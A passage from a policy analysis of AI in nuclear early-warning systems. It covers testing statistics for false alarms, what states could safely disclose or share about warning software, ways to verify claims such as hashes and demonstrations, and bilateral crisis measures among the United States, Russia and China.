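Declarations about design can be more informative than the 2024 pledge because some states could not truthfully make them. If Russia declined to promise separation, or China declined to promise two independent channels, other governments would learn something, though they might not be sure what. States also have less reason to lie about some principles than others. A state that secretly ran both channels through one model would mostly endanger itself, so its rivals have some reason to believe its promise to keep them independent. The promise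 may also change little, since the state already has a reason to keep it. A false declaration is more tempting with a probability ceiling, because a state gains credit from claiming a low figure and risks nothing by being wrong until a launch happens.

Much of a declaration's value would be domestic. If an upgrade linked the warning network to the launch network, an engineer who noticed or a legislator who controlled the budget could cite the declaration in objecting. Independent audits, which Kimball recommends, would strengthen this domestic check even if the auditors published only a signed conclusion.

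States could adopt the same wording and still follow different practices. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the US and China cannot use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy. "Separate" and "independent" would also need common definitions. One government might call two networks separate if there is a firewall between them, while another might use the word only for networks with no cable connecting them.

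### The principles against the four tests

| Principle | Clear wording? | Workable at home? | Can others check it? | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical separation | Yes, if it names the networks | Yes, but harder as systems merge | No | Likely, except for Perimeter |
| Independent channels | Only with a list of what counts as shared | Hard without two types of sensor | No | Possible for the United States, doubtful for China |
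| Probability ceiling | Clear number, unclear event | Nobody can reliably estimate it | No | Unlikely |
| Fail-safe reviews | Yes, if it sets interval, scope and independence | Yes | Partly | Most likely |

Reviews are the easiest of these principles for other governments to check, because reviews leave a public record. Those governments can see that a legislature ordered a review and that the committee reported, and NTI lists the final report of the latest US review among its downloads. But other governments cannot tell from this whether the reviewed government fixed the problems the reviewers found.

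Independent channels are difficult even for a willing state. Britain, for example, relies partly on American warning data, so a British promise that its channels do not share a model would depend on software in the United States. Britain could declare only what it knew about its own equipment, or ask the United States for an assurance.

The ceiling faces a political objection as well as the technical one. A leader who announced it would be telling the public that the state accepts some chance of launching a nuclear weapon by mistake, and opponents would quote the number without the explanation. Governments might accept a confidential target more readily, but it would do little to reassure anyone else.

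Fail-safe reviews have the widest support so far. NTI and its partners have held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. Russia is not among them, although Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, joined a 2023 statement urging all nuclear-weapon states to carry out reviews. It may also be easier to commit now than later. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other military uses. A declaration made now would constrain fewer existing programs, but officials focused on other uses may see little reason to write one.

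## Sharing how warning and decision-support AI is tested

A government that declares a design principle still has to check whether its system works, through testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testers run the system and record what happens, and evaluators judge whether the results are good enough. Verification checks whether the system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether a system that meets the specification does the job. For example, if a contract requires a plume classifier to label 99 percent of a set of test plumes correctly, a classifier that does so passes verification. It still fails validation if it mislabels real plumes because they look different from those in the set.

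Since 2025, several research groups have suggested that nuclear-armed states share some of this testing work. A state could do so without removing any software, and its rivals would benefit if either side made fewer mistakes.

### What testers would do

Testers can feed the software simulated data from attacks of different sizes, with some satellites or radars out of service, and count the attacks it misses. They can also replay recorded sensor data from years of ordinary operation. No nuclear attack took place in those years, so any attack the software reports is a false alarm. Replay can run much faster than real time, but the recordings contain only the data that the older equipment kept. If a filter discarded faint returns 20 years ago, testers can't find out how the new software would have treated them.

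Trials with operators measure how often crews catch the software's mistakes. But crews in a trial expect something to happen, and on an ordinary shift almost nothing does. Inserting false alarms into normal shifts without notice would be more realistic but also riskier. The 1979 false alarm began with exercise data in the live warning system. Running trials in a separate room with identical screens is safer but less realistic.

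Other testers play the adversary. They might imitate a missile plume, jam a radar or corrupt the data a model trains on. Testers need to repeat all these tests after each update, because a change that improves one result can worsen another. If they use the same cases every time, the contractor may end up tuning the software to those cases, so some should stay secret even from the contractor.

Decision support tools are harder to test because many of their outputs, such as forecasts of an adversary's reaction, have no known correct answer. Testers can at least check whether a summary of thousands of messages mentions a planted one asking for talks. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop commonly agreed on the need for more psychological research into how people respond to different framings, patterns of options and styles of presentation, with or without AI.

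### No real attacks to learn from

Warning software is hard to train and test because there are few recorded nuclear attacks, so testers have to simulate most of their examples.

Simulations reflect what their makers expect. If a classifier detected all of 3,000 simulated attacks, that would be good evidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks like those. But if one real attack in ten were of a kind that nobody simulated, and the classifier missed half of these, it would miss about 5 percent of real attacks, 50 times that limit. Testing it on more simulated attacks of the same kinds would not reveal the error.

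The problem is worse if one simulator produces both the training and test data, because a high score may then show only that the model has learned the simulator. A second team could build its own simulator from different assumptions. Russian engineers know the most about how a Russian missile attack would look, but they are the least likely to help.

Replay, by contrast, uses real data, but the data contain only the false alarms that happened to occur in the recorded years. Su and colleagues use the 1983 Soviet false alarm to illustrate the danger of relying on immature or insufficiently tested systems. Replaying recordings would not have exposed the fault unless they included the unusual angle of sunlight that caused the alarm.

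### How long a clean test has to run

Suppose the chance of a false alarm in one trial is *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. Testers usually want 95 percent confidence, so they look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

e⁻ⁿᵖ = 0.05, so np = 3.0 and p = 3/n

If *n* trials produce no false alarms, the 95 percent upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 3/*n*. For a warning system that runs continuously, *n* can be the number of system-years. Showing at that confidence level that it raises fewer than one false alarm per century (0.01 per year) takes about 3 ÷ 0.01 = 300 system-years without a false alarm.

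| Running time without a false alarm | What it shows, with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Fewer than 12 false alarms a year |
| 1 year | Fewer than 3 a year |
| 10 years | Fewer than 1 every 3 years 4 months |
| 30 years | Fewer than 1 a decade |
| 300 years | Fewer than 1 a century |

There are few quick ways to accumulate system-years of testing. Replaying the same ten years of data 30 times does not add up to 300 system-years, because frozen software will usually give the same result each time. Running 300 copies for a year on the same satellite feed has the same flaw. Using different satellites helps more, though two that watch the same clouds may produce the same error.

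The requirement is also hard to meet, because a system that averages one false alarm per century has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 years without one. A system would need a true rate of about one false alarm in 2,850 years to have a 90 percent chance of passing. If one false alarm did occur, the testers would need about 474 system-years in all to reach the same conclusion. No test of this kind could come close to verifying the ceiling of 1 in 10 million a year that Saltini and Pan proposed for accidental launches.

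Updates make matters worse, because if a contractor changes the software every three months, no version runs on live data long enough for testers to establish more than the first row of the table. Testers can argue that a small change leaves most of the earlier evidence valid, but it is hard to know which changes to a learned model are small.

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet, so it does not apply to deception, where an adversary would look for the one trick that works. If a friendly team fails to deceive the system a thousand times, that is weak evidence that a more skilled team would also fail.

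Designers of nuclear warheads found a partial way around a similar problem. They wanted the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in abnormal conditions, such as a fire, to be less than one in a million. Testing this directly would take about three million trials without a failure. They instead put two independent switches in the firing circuit, each with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of closing by mistake. About 3,000 trials of each switch without a failure would support that figure. The method works only if the switches fail independently, and the same would be true of the infrared and radar channels of a warning system if a state tested them separately in this way.

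### What states could share

Testing information varies greatly in how much it would help an attacker. The table runs from the least to the most sensitive.

| What a state shares | Example | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What counts as a false alarm | Almost nothing |
| List of tests run | "We run trials with tired crews" | Notice which tests are missing |
| Acceptance criteria | Fewer than one false alarm per century | Plan an attack that falls below a detection requirement |
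| Lessons from failures | Sunlight on clouds can look like a plume | Imitate a fault that remains unfixed |
| Methods for generating test data | How to simulate a plume | Train better software, or learn how well the state knows its missiles |
| Results | The system misses 2 percent of small attacks | Choose the attack most likely to go unseen |

States would need shared definitions to compare test results. One state might count every wrong automatic alert as a false alarm, and another only those that reach a warning conference. Both could truthfully report one a year while their systems performed very differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* builds on a public risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so some terms are already public. "Testing AI for nuclear risk" also needs a definition,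 because US agencies already test commercial models for whether they could add to nuclear and radiological dangers, which is a separate question from whether a warning system works.

Acceptance criteria should be split according to how much they would reveal to an attacker. An attacker would learn little from a limit on false alarms, and the public safety goals for warheads are a precedent for publishing one. A detection requirement could reveal more. If a state announced that its system must detect 99 percent of attacks with ten or more missiles, a rival might infer that an attack with nine missiles had a better chance of evading detection.

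Lessons from failures become safer to share over time. The causes of the 1979 and 1980 false alarms are public, and it is hard to see how knowing about a faulty chip that was replaced long ago would help an attacker. A state could agree to describe a failure after fixing the fault.

For the two most sensitive rows, states could run a more limited test using an agreed list of 1,000 past space launches, which are public events. Each state would replay its own recordings of the launches and report only whether its software mistook any for an attack, without sharing sensor data. If the software mistook none, that would put its error rate below about 0.3 percent for launches of that kind, provided it had not been trained on the listed launches.

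### What the United States shared about coded locks

The best-known precedent concerns permissive action links, locks that stop a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States developed them largely because it was concerned about its weapons in allied countries. American inspectors in Germany and Turkey had found aircraft ready for takeoff with live nuclear weapons on board, foreign pilots in the cockpit and a single young American sentry on the tarmac.

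The early dates are fairly clear. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains a May 22 memorandum giving President Kennedy options and June 6 pages outlining a crash program for weapons in Europe. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) followed on March 22. Allied governments whose pilots flew with these weapons must have learned that the locks existed, but the United States controlled the codes.

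Accounts differ on when Washington told Moscow about the locks. Su and colleagues describe nuclear-armed states cooperating to develop them in the 1980s, and cite a 1987 journal article whose title includes the phrase "a description and proposal". But the locks are two decades older, and other accounts put the disclosure in the early 1960s, soon after the program began, which seems more likely. The two American memoranda don't settle the question because they concern weapons in NATO countries. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) dates the cooperation only to the Cold War.

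Whatever the date, the United States seems to have shared mainly the idea of the lock, not the engineering. The idea was useful by itself, since a country that knows such a lock is possible can have its own engineers design one. The less sensitive rows in the table are useful in much the same way. For example, any warning center could act without help on the advice to test a system on crews at the end of a night shift.

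The comparison fails in one important way, because knowing about the lock did not make it easier to open. Later American versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock, and their designers believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set it off without the code. Only the code had to stay secret, and officers could change it. A warning system has no such code to change, so if a rival learns that it performs badly against a certain kind of attack, its owner has to repair the system, which could take years.

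The locks also show that practice can lag years behind an announced policy. In 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's program began, the US defense secretary learned that many American tactical nuclear weapons still had no locks. A foreign government that had heard about the program in the 1960s would probably have assumed otherwise.

### Proposals since 2025

The existing proposals would mostly stay near the top of the table. The Federation of American Scientists recommends dedicated channels with other nuclear powers, starting with confidence-building measures and shared terminology. RAND considers it safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and instead discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting, which roughly match lists of tests and lessons from failures.

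Su and colleagues go furthest, suggesting that thorough TEVV standards, with regular reviews and updates, become a principle for AI in the nuclear field. States that already cooperate on strategic matters could develop common frameworks for assessing AI risks. Nuclear-armed states more widely might later share best practice on safety protocols and set common safety and performance standards. Su and colleagues do not say which tests the standards would include or what would count as passing.

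The United States would have to agree on how to test these systems before it had much to share. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop in February 2025 knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for assessing AI in nuclear command systems. The risk framework in the Federation's later memo could supply some, but its tests call for operational data that may be highly sensitive, which would make the most revealing tests the hardest to share.

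### Helping a rival, or reassuring it too much

The United States might not want Russian or Chinese warning systems to improve. The usual reply is that a rival's false alarm endangers the country the rival would strike in response, so each side gains when the other has fewer false alarms. RAND accepts this argument for the coded locks and for AI, but warns that the United States should not advance China's AI capabilities while helping to make Chinese AI safer.

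That distinction is hard to maintain for test data, because labeled plumes that can test a classifier can also train one. Better classifiers might then be used for missile defense or for tracking mobile launchers. The objection is much weaker for vocabulary, false-alarm criteria and lessons from old failures, which do little to improve detection.

Another drawback, which has received less attention, is that if every nuclear-armed state tested its software with the same methods and cases, their systems might end up with the same blind spots. An unusual event could then cause false alarms in two rival countries at the same time, and each might see the other's sudden alert as confirmation that its own alarm was real. States that share cases should therefore keep testing with their own as well.

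Shared methods may also give false comfort. A leader who hears that the software has passed an internationally agreed test may question its next warning less, which would worsen automation bias. One safeguard is to report the length of the test along with its result. A year of testing without a false alarm sounds impressive, but it shows only with 95 percent confidence that the software would produce fewer than three a year, a rate that would worry most people. Sharing might also reassure rivals that a state tests carefully when it has only published a list. But not sharing has dangers too. Workshop participants feared that states may assume the worst about an adversary's use of AI, for example that it has connected its warning system to automatic launches.

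### What rivals might agree to

Such an agreement could be clear if it named the items to exchange. It might commit each party to publish the kinds of tests it runs, its definition of a false alarm and the length of its longest error-free run on the current version of the software. A promise to "share best practice" would be unclear, since a state could meet it by releasing general publicity material.

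A state that already tests its systems could do most of this domestically, since it would mainly have to write down what it does. Publishing how long a system has run without error may embarrass officials, because nearly every figure would be short.

Other governments could check whether a state had done enough testing to support its claimed error rate, although they could not verify that it had run the tests. If a state claimed fewer than one false alarm per century for software it had installed a year earlier, others would know that a year of live operation could not support the claim, and could ask what other evidence the state had. This check is modest, but it does not require access to a warning center.

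The political obstacles are larger. Su and colleagues point to poor relations and general distrust among nuclear-armed states, and to large differences in how far each has integrated military AI. A state that is behind may not want to disclose that, while one that is ahead would reveal more than it learned. Russia has at least listed comprehensive testing among its safeguards for autonomous weapons, so it could exchange lists of tests without accepting Western terms about human control.

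The contacts that made earlier cooperation between the United States and China possible have weakened. RAND concludes from the history of the locks that past engagement between specialists can be critical to later cooperation. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) summarizes a Stanford program with Chinese nuclear experts that ran from 2014 to 2020 and built on long relationships between the two countries' scientists. The program's topics included security against nuclear terrorism. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, although experts from both countries met near Beijing in July 2026. Those talks concern nuclear security, but similar meetings could discuss definitions and past false alarms.

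Allies could start sooner and share more. Britain already receives American warning data, so the two governments could compare actual test results in secret. Sharing with India and Pakistan is legally complicated because the NPT counts them as non-nuclear-weapon states and forbids the five recognized nuclear powers to help such states acquire nuclear weapons. Advice on testing warning software probably doesn't count as such help, but government lawyers would want to settle the point before anyone offered more than shared vocabulary.

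## What can be disclosed without helping an attacker

A rival can learn something from test results about how careful a state is, but not whether a person or a program decides that an attack is under way. The facts that would settle that question may also reveal how to make the system fail, and the government that most needs the reassurance is usually the one most likely to exploit those facts.

A state needs to see enough to judge whether its adversary is complying with an arms control agreement, but that access can expose the adversary's weaknesses, which the state could use in a later war. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this conflict to explain why arms control is rare. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarizes their argument and applies it to agreements on large AI training runs. The conflict is worst when a state cannot learn enough from outside, and when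 permitted and prohibited activities share a building. Satellites can easily count missile silos, which are large and fixed, but a fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Warning software resembles the fermenter, because a visitor who came to watch the officers would also see the displays.

Disclosure makes a state safer if it reduces the danger from a frightened rival more than it increases the danger from an attack on the warning system. Rivals are reassured mostly by facts about people, such as who must agree before a warning goes to the president, while attackers are helped mostly by facts about errors, such as which launches the software misses. A state could in principle publish the first kind and keep the second secret. But the facts about people are hard to prove, because a rival that doubts them will ask to see the system those people use, which could reveal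 its errors.

### Blinding, spoofing and poisoning

Blinding a warning system means stopping data from reaching it, for example by jamming or disabling a sensor or cutting a communications link. To plan this, an attacker needs to know which channels the system depends on and whether any others would still work. But officers who suddenly lose a satellite may suspect that an attack is coming.

Spoofing means feeding the system signals that it misreads. A state might do this to hide a real attack, and a third party might do it to create a false alarm. The most useful thing for a spoofer to know is what the system classifies as an attack.

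Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later makes a mistake the attacker has chosen. The attacker must know where the training data come from and have some way to alter them. A hand-written program has no training data to poison, though an intruder could still tamper with its code.

Hays notes that the digital modernization of American NC3 brings new cyber, space and electronic vulnerabilities. Secrecy does not remove them, and an intruder could find some without a public document. A disclosure therefore does harm only to the extent that it adds to what a capable intelligence service already knows, and for a large, much-studied system it may add little.

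### Seven disclosures and two states

Comparing two hypothetical states shows how much the harm from disclosure depends on who is disclosing. The large state has hundreds of missiles, submarines at sea, infrared satellites and a ring of radars. The small state has 50 land-based missiles, one long-range radar and no satellites.

| What the state discloses | Reassurance for a rival | Risk for the large state | Risk for the small state |
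|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on human control | Low | Very low | Low, unless it reveals that everything depends on one leader |
| Roles of people and machines | Medium to high | Low | Medium if it includes staffing and timing |
| Number and independence of channels | High if there are several | Low | High |
| Type of model | Low to medium | Medium | Medium to high |
| Training data | Low | High | High |
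| Thresholds | Low | High | Very high |
| Code | Low without proof that it is in use | Very high | Very high |

#### Policy and roles

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recommends that nuclear powers publicly define their AI terms and state their doctrines on AI and nuclear weapons. According to Su and colleagues, "NC3" has a narrower meaning in China than in the United States, referring mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems. Both governments could therefore promise human control over "NC3" and mean different things.

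An attacker can learn almost nothing useful from a policy unless it identifies who can order retaliation. If the small state announced that only its leader could do so, an enemy might conclude that killing the leader would prevent retaliation. The state could avoid this by promising that people will make every decision, without saying which people or what happens if they die.

A description of roles answers the rival's question more directly. The large state could explain that software labels a launch, an officer compares the label with data from another sensor, and a commander signs the assessment. Much of this is already public for the United States. The small state could describe its own procedure in the same way, but it should leave out how many officers are on duty and how long each check takes. An enemy could use those figures to work out, for example, that one crew can check only six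 objects in the time available, so a seventh might go unchecked.

#### Sensor channels

Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of blinding any one channel, and the channels are independent. The chance of blinding all of them is 30 percent for a small state with one channel and about 0.8 percent (0.3⁴) for a large state with four. Disclosing the number of channels would therefore discourage an attack on the large state's system and encourage one on the small state's.

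The large state also has little to hide, since other countries can see its radars and track its satellites. It should still be careful about claims that its two warning channels are independent. Saying that no single fault can disable both is reassuring, but listing the components they share would show an attacker where to begin.

If the small state admitted that it has only one channel, it would also fail to reassure its rival, which would learn that no second sensor can catch a false alarm. The rival may already have worked this out by counting radars, in which case staying silent protects the small state less than it hopes.

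#### Model type and training data

If a state discloses that its warning system uses a trained classifier, it narrows an attacker's search, because learned models share some known weaknesses. Disclosing that the system uses only hand-written rules might reassure a rival that distrusts learned models, but it would also tell an attacker that the rules are fixed.

The small state faces an extra risk if it has adapted a model that anyone can download. Naming that model would let an attacker practice on a copy, so doing so would be almost as revealing as publishing the code. The large state is more likely to have built its own model.

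A list of training data reveals what the data omit and may reveal where someone could insert false examples, but it would give a rival only a rough idea of the model's quality. Some general statements seem safe enough, such as a promise that the data include all publicly announced space launches since a given year. This would help reassure a country that launches many satellites that the model will not mistake its rockets for missiles.

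#### Thresholds and code

Disclosing thresholds, like disclosing detection requirements, would show an attacker what to stay below. The large state has some protection because it has several kinds of sensor, but the small state has no such protection. A rival would also learn little about human control from a threshold, because a careful officer and an unsupervised program could both use the same one.

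Publishing the system's code would be the most complete disclosure, but one of the least useful. A rival could not tell whether the warning center was running the published version, and an attacker could test the code privately until they found an input that made it give a wrong result.

Riskier disclosures are therefore not always more reassuring. Disclosing the roles of people and machines is fairly reassuring and fairly safe, while disclosing thresholds and code is dangerous and reveals little about who decides. The number of channels is the hardest item, because the same rule affects the two states very unequally.

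### Why a state may prefer ambiguity

A small nuclear state has a reason to keep its rival guessing about whether it would detect an attack in time. Suppose the state has 50 missiles and the rival's first strike would destroy 45 of them if they stayed on the ground. If the state detected the attack and launched before the strike landed, the rival would face all 50. A rival who thought there was a 20 percent chance of this would expect to face 14 missiles on average (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 5).

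If the true chance were 5 percent, disclosing it honestly would lower the enemy's expectation to about seven. This would halve the retaliation the enemy feared, even though the small state had lost no missiles.

NBC News reported that the official leading the Pentagon's review of nuclear strategy wants to de-emphasize, but keep, the requirement for "damage limitation", according to Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). That requirement calls for a massive strike to destroy as many of an adversary's nuclear systems as possible. A government that expects to be the target of such a strike is unlikely to tell Washington about the gaps in its warning network.

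If states with good warning systems publish their strengths, observers will assume that states that say nothing have something to hide. The small state would then lose its ambiguity without disclosing anything. It would probably accept a common declaration only if the required answers did not rank states by capability, which is a reason to ask about roles rather than channels.

Progressive Hub's *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda* reports Korda's argument that ambiguity about stockpiles, deployments and policies on nuclear use encourages worst-case assumptions and makes miscalculation more likely, especially when tensions are high. Korda also cites Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official, who suggests that transparency can strengthen American deterrence. Their argument is about arsenals, and it is stronger for a state with a large force that would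 survive an attack than for one whose force might not.

A state might also want its enemy to fear that retaliation is automatic, since a machine would not hesitate as a person might. But a rival that suspects automation may also fear being hit by mistake. The Soviet Union did not publicly announce Perimeter when it built the system, so it cannot have relied on publicity for deterrence.

A state can say clearly that people judge every warning without revealing how well it can detect an attack. The small state's figure of 14 expected missiles depends on its enemy's guess about detection, and would stay the same if officers checked each alarm, provided the checks did not take too long.

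### Why a rival may not believe it

A state that let software alone judge whether it was under attack would have good reason to deny it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state's warning is automated, and that an automated state would claim human control nine times out of ten. A state with real human control would always claim it. After hearing the claim, the rival should still put the chance of automation at 28 percent (0.27 ÷ 0.97).

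If the state offers evidence that an automated system could fake only one time in ten, the chance that its system is automated falls from 30 percent to about 4 percent (0.03 ÷ 0.73). The value of a disclosure depends on how hard it would be to fake, and a detailed false statement may be no harder to write than a vague one.

Even accurate evidence goes out of date. A contractor could replace the software a week after a demonstration, and an order could change the officers' role within hours. A state might also show one system and hide another. A rival that knows about the danger of spoofing may suspect that the published details are meant to mislead it into planning around weaknesses that do not exist.

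Governments also tend to trust what they observe over what others declare. In its November 2025 white paper, China said that it keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum its security requires and is improving its strategic early warning. Liang (2026) contrasts this with an American intelligence assessment that China has loaded missiles into about 100 new silos. The Pentagon also reported that China launched several ICBMs in quick succession in December 2024, and took this as a sign that China could fire many silo-based missiles rapidly. The white paper neither confirmed the Pentagon's claim that China is working towards launching on early warning nor persuaded the Pentagon to drop it.

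How much proof is enough is partly a political choice. Daley recalls that in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Opponents of an agreement on warning software could make a similar political choice by treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it.

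### Ways to give evidence without the design

Daley calls for "filterability", by which he means that inspectors should be able to find out whether a state is complying separately from any other information, and that the state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He doubts that anyone can fully guarantee this against a hostile government. Four methods would partly achieve it.

#### Declaring functions

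A state could describe what its system does without explaining how. For example, it could declare that no message that an attack is under way reaches the head of state until a named officer has compared two sources that fail independently. A rival could hold the state to that specific commitment, which reveals no sensor, supplier or time limit. A declaration that warning software has no connection to launch authority would work the same way. Kimball, who proposes that separation, refers readers to José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's *Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) for further discussion.

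States have used this method in a general form for years. The pledges on human control are declarations of function, and the American handbook on nuclear matters describes the steps from surveillance to assessment without revealing their settings. There is no well-known example of a state publishing such a declaration for learned software in its warning centers. A small state could do so as safely as a large one if the text avoided numbers. A state with only one radar could not truthfully promise to use two independent sources, but it could promise that an officer would label a warning from a single source as unconfirmed.

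#### Demonstrating on a dummy system

A state could build a replica of a warning center, load it with invented data and invite foreign officers to watch a crew handle a false alarm. The visitors would choose the scenario from a list on the day, so the hosts could not rehearse just one response. They would see whether the crew could disagree with the software and what happened when the crew did.

The closest precedents come from work on verifying warhead dismantlement. In the late 2000s, Britain and Norway ran exercises in which inspectors followed the dismantlement of a mock weapon. They also developed an "information barrier", a device that measures an object's radiation but shows inspectors only a green or red light. The nearest thing to a precedent for warning data is the joint watch for missile launches that Russian and American officers kept in Colorado at the turn of the year 2000.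 The officers shared warning information but did not test how either side's software worked.

A replica cannot prove that the real center works the same way. It also reveals something about the real center, because its crew will tend to show the displays and procedures they were trained on. The state could reduce this risk by using a generic screen, but the demonstration would be less convincing. The small state might need outside help to build a replica and would have few spare officers to run it.

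#### Briefing a few experts

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts on the AI tools in their command systems and their steps to reduce the risks. Daley suggests a cleared or jointly trusted panel for sensitive tests of monitoring systems. The panel would protect the methods and release the conclusions with their range of uncertainty. For warning software, such a panel might report that it saw evidence of a human check in every exercise it reviewed, but could not assess one part of the system.

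A smaller panel is less likely to leak. If each member had a 2 percent chance per year of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be 64 percent for a panel of ten and 26 percent for a panel of three. Governments would also expect members from rival states to report home, deliberately and legally, so a state should tell the panel only what it could tolerate the rival knowing. That would include roles and perhaps the type of model, but not thresholds.

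The Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. Daley cites this work as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but warns that 20 years is too slow for AI. Unofficial dialogues, such as the Normandy P5 Initiative on nuclear risk and AI, are quicker to arrange. Their participants can discuss definitions and scenarios but have no authority to reveal how a real warning center works.

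#### Cryptographic and third-party checks

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string completely, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from it. An auditor trusted by both sides could examine a state's warning software and give the rival its hash. If the state later reported the same hash, the software would be the version the auditor had seen.

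Hashes could also protect records of human decisions. Each day the state would send its rival the hash of a log naming the officers who signed assessments. After a false alarm, the rival could ask to see that day's log and check it against the hash, which would reveal any later changes. The logs for all other days would stay secret. Neither technique proves that the hashed software is the software running in the center, or that the officer who signed an assessment had thought about it. The dates of new software hashes would also show how often the state updated its system. Daley warns that a rival could store this sort of side information and analyze it later with better tools.

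A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. In many versions, the doubting party sets a random challenge in each round, and a cheat has a 50% chance of passing it. The chance of a cheat passing 20 rounds is about one in a million (0.5²⁰). A state might use such a proof to show that its classifier had labeled none of an agreed set of space launches as attacks, without revealing the classifier.

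Researchers at Princeton tested a physical version of this idea in 2016, using neutrons to compare arrangements of metal cubes that stood in for warheads. Nobody has publicly shown a version that works on a nuclear warning system. Proofs about large learned models take a great deal of computing, and the state would also have to prove that the sensor recordings it used as input were genuine. As Daley points out, a well-designed protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but it does not determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept.

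### The methods against the four tests

Declarations of function can be clear if they say what must happen before a warning moves to the next person. For a demonstration, the rules matter more than the wording, especially the rule on who picks the scenario. A cryptographic check has the most precise meaning of the four, but officials reporting the result to a minister could easily turn "the software has not changed" into "the software is safe."

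A declaration takes almost no money or work from the state making it, and a short briefing takes little. A dummy center would need staff, money and a security review of every screen. Hashing a file is simple, but letting an outside auditor read it is a much larger step, and a state that bought its software abroad might need the supplier's permission.

On the third test, the methods that other governments can check best are also those that states have never used for nuclear warning. A declaration gives other governments nothing to inspect, but they can ask questions at a demonstration or briefing, and a hash lets them confirm one narrow fact without visiting. Inspections have also declined in general. New START, the last binding transparency framework for American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms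 Control Verification*, adds that AI in command systems is hard to monitor with the inspections and missile telemetry that older agreements relied on.

Acceptance probably depends on starting with the least revealing method. The United States could readily declare the roles of its warning officers, since most are already public. China might be willing to state a function, as its white paper did for weapons. But it has more reason than the United States to protect the details of a network it is still building, and the Pentagon sees "no appetite" in Beijing for arms control talks. Russia would have to decide what to say about Perimeter. India and Pakistan might accept a declaration about roles if it did not ask how many sensors they have or how few seconds their officers get.

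## Bilateral measures between the United States, Russia and China

Two governments can privately tell each other things that neither would publish, such as details of a software fault. A private message reaches fewer potential attackers than a public declaration, and it usually goes to the rival with the most reason to worry. The four main ideas for bilateral measures on nuclear warning are notifying the other side of warning failures, agreeing on a protocol for calls during a suspected false alarm, exchanging information about which functions humans will continue to perform, and expanding the 2024 Biden–Xi statement. Washington and Moscow have tried versions of the first two.

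### The four measures

#### Notifying each other of failures

Two states could agree that if one's warning software wrongly reports an attack, it will tell the other, perhaps within 24 hours, what happened and whether it has fixed the fault. No government seems to have proposed this for nuclear warning. The closest measure is the AI-incident channel that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up in September 2026. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would have to require its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then agree on a threshold for telling each other. His example of a trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution adds that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command and control.

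The usefulness of such a rule would depend largely on its reporting threshold. The Senate's 1980 investigation counted the alarms in the US warning system over 18 months. Staff quickly dismissed 3,703 of them as routine. Another 147 were serious enough that staff had to evaluate whether an attack was under way, and four led commanders to raise the readiness of some forces. If the United States had been required to report every alarm, it would have sent Moscow about seven messages a day. Reporting only the 147 would have meant one message every four days, and reporting only the four would have meant one every four or five months.

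Only the last of these rates would keep a leader's attention. But a threshold based on readiness would leave out alarms like the one Stanislav Petrov dismissed as false in 1983, which revealed more about the software than most false alarms do. A better rule might cover any alarm that software rated as a probable attack and a person then rejected.

#### Calling during a suspected false alarm

A protocol would settle in advance who calls, on which line, and what the message must contain. Xi came closest to proposing one at the three-way summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that he suggested a crisis-communication mechanism for the three countries. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* describes his proposal more loosely, as open channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. Neither account mentions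 false alarms.

Time is the main difficulty. The Washington–Moscow hotline carries written messages, which staff must translate. Suppose a question takes three minutes to write, translate and deliver, the other side needs two minutes to find the answer, and the reply takes another three. On Blair's timeline, a question begun at minute 4 would be answered at minute 12, about when the radar reports arrive anyway.

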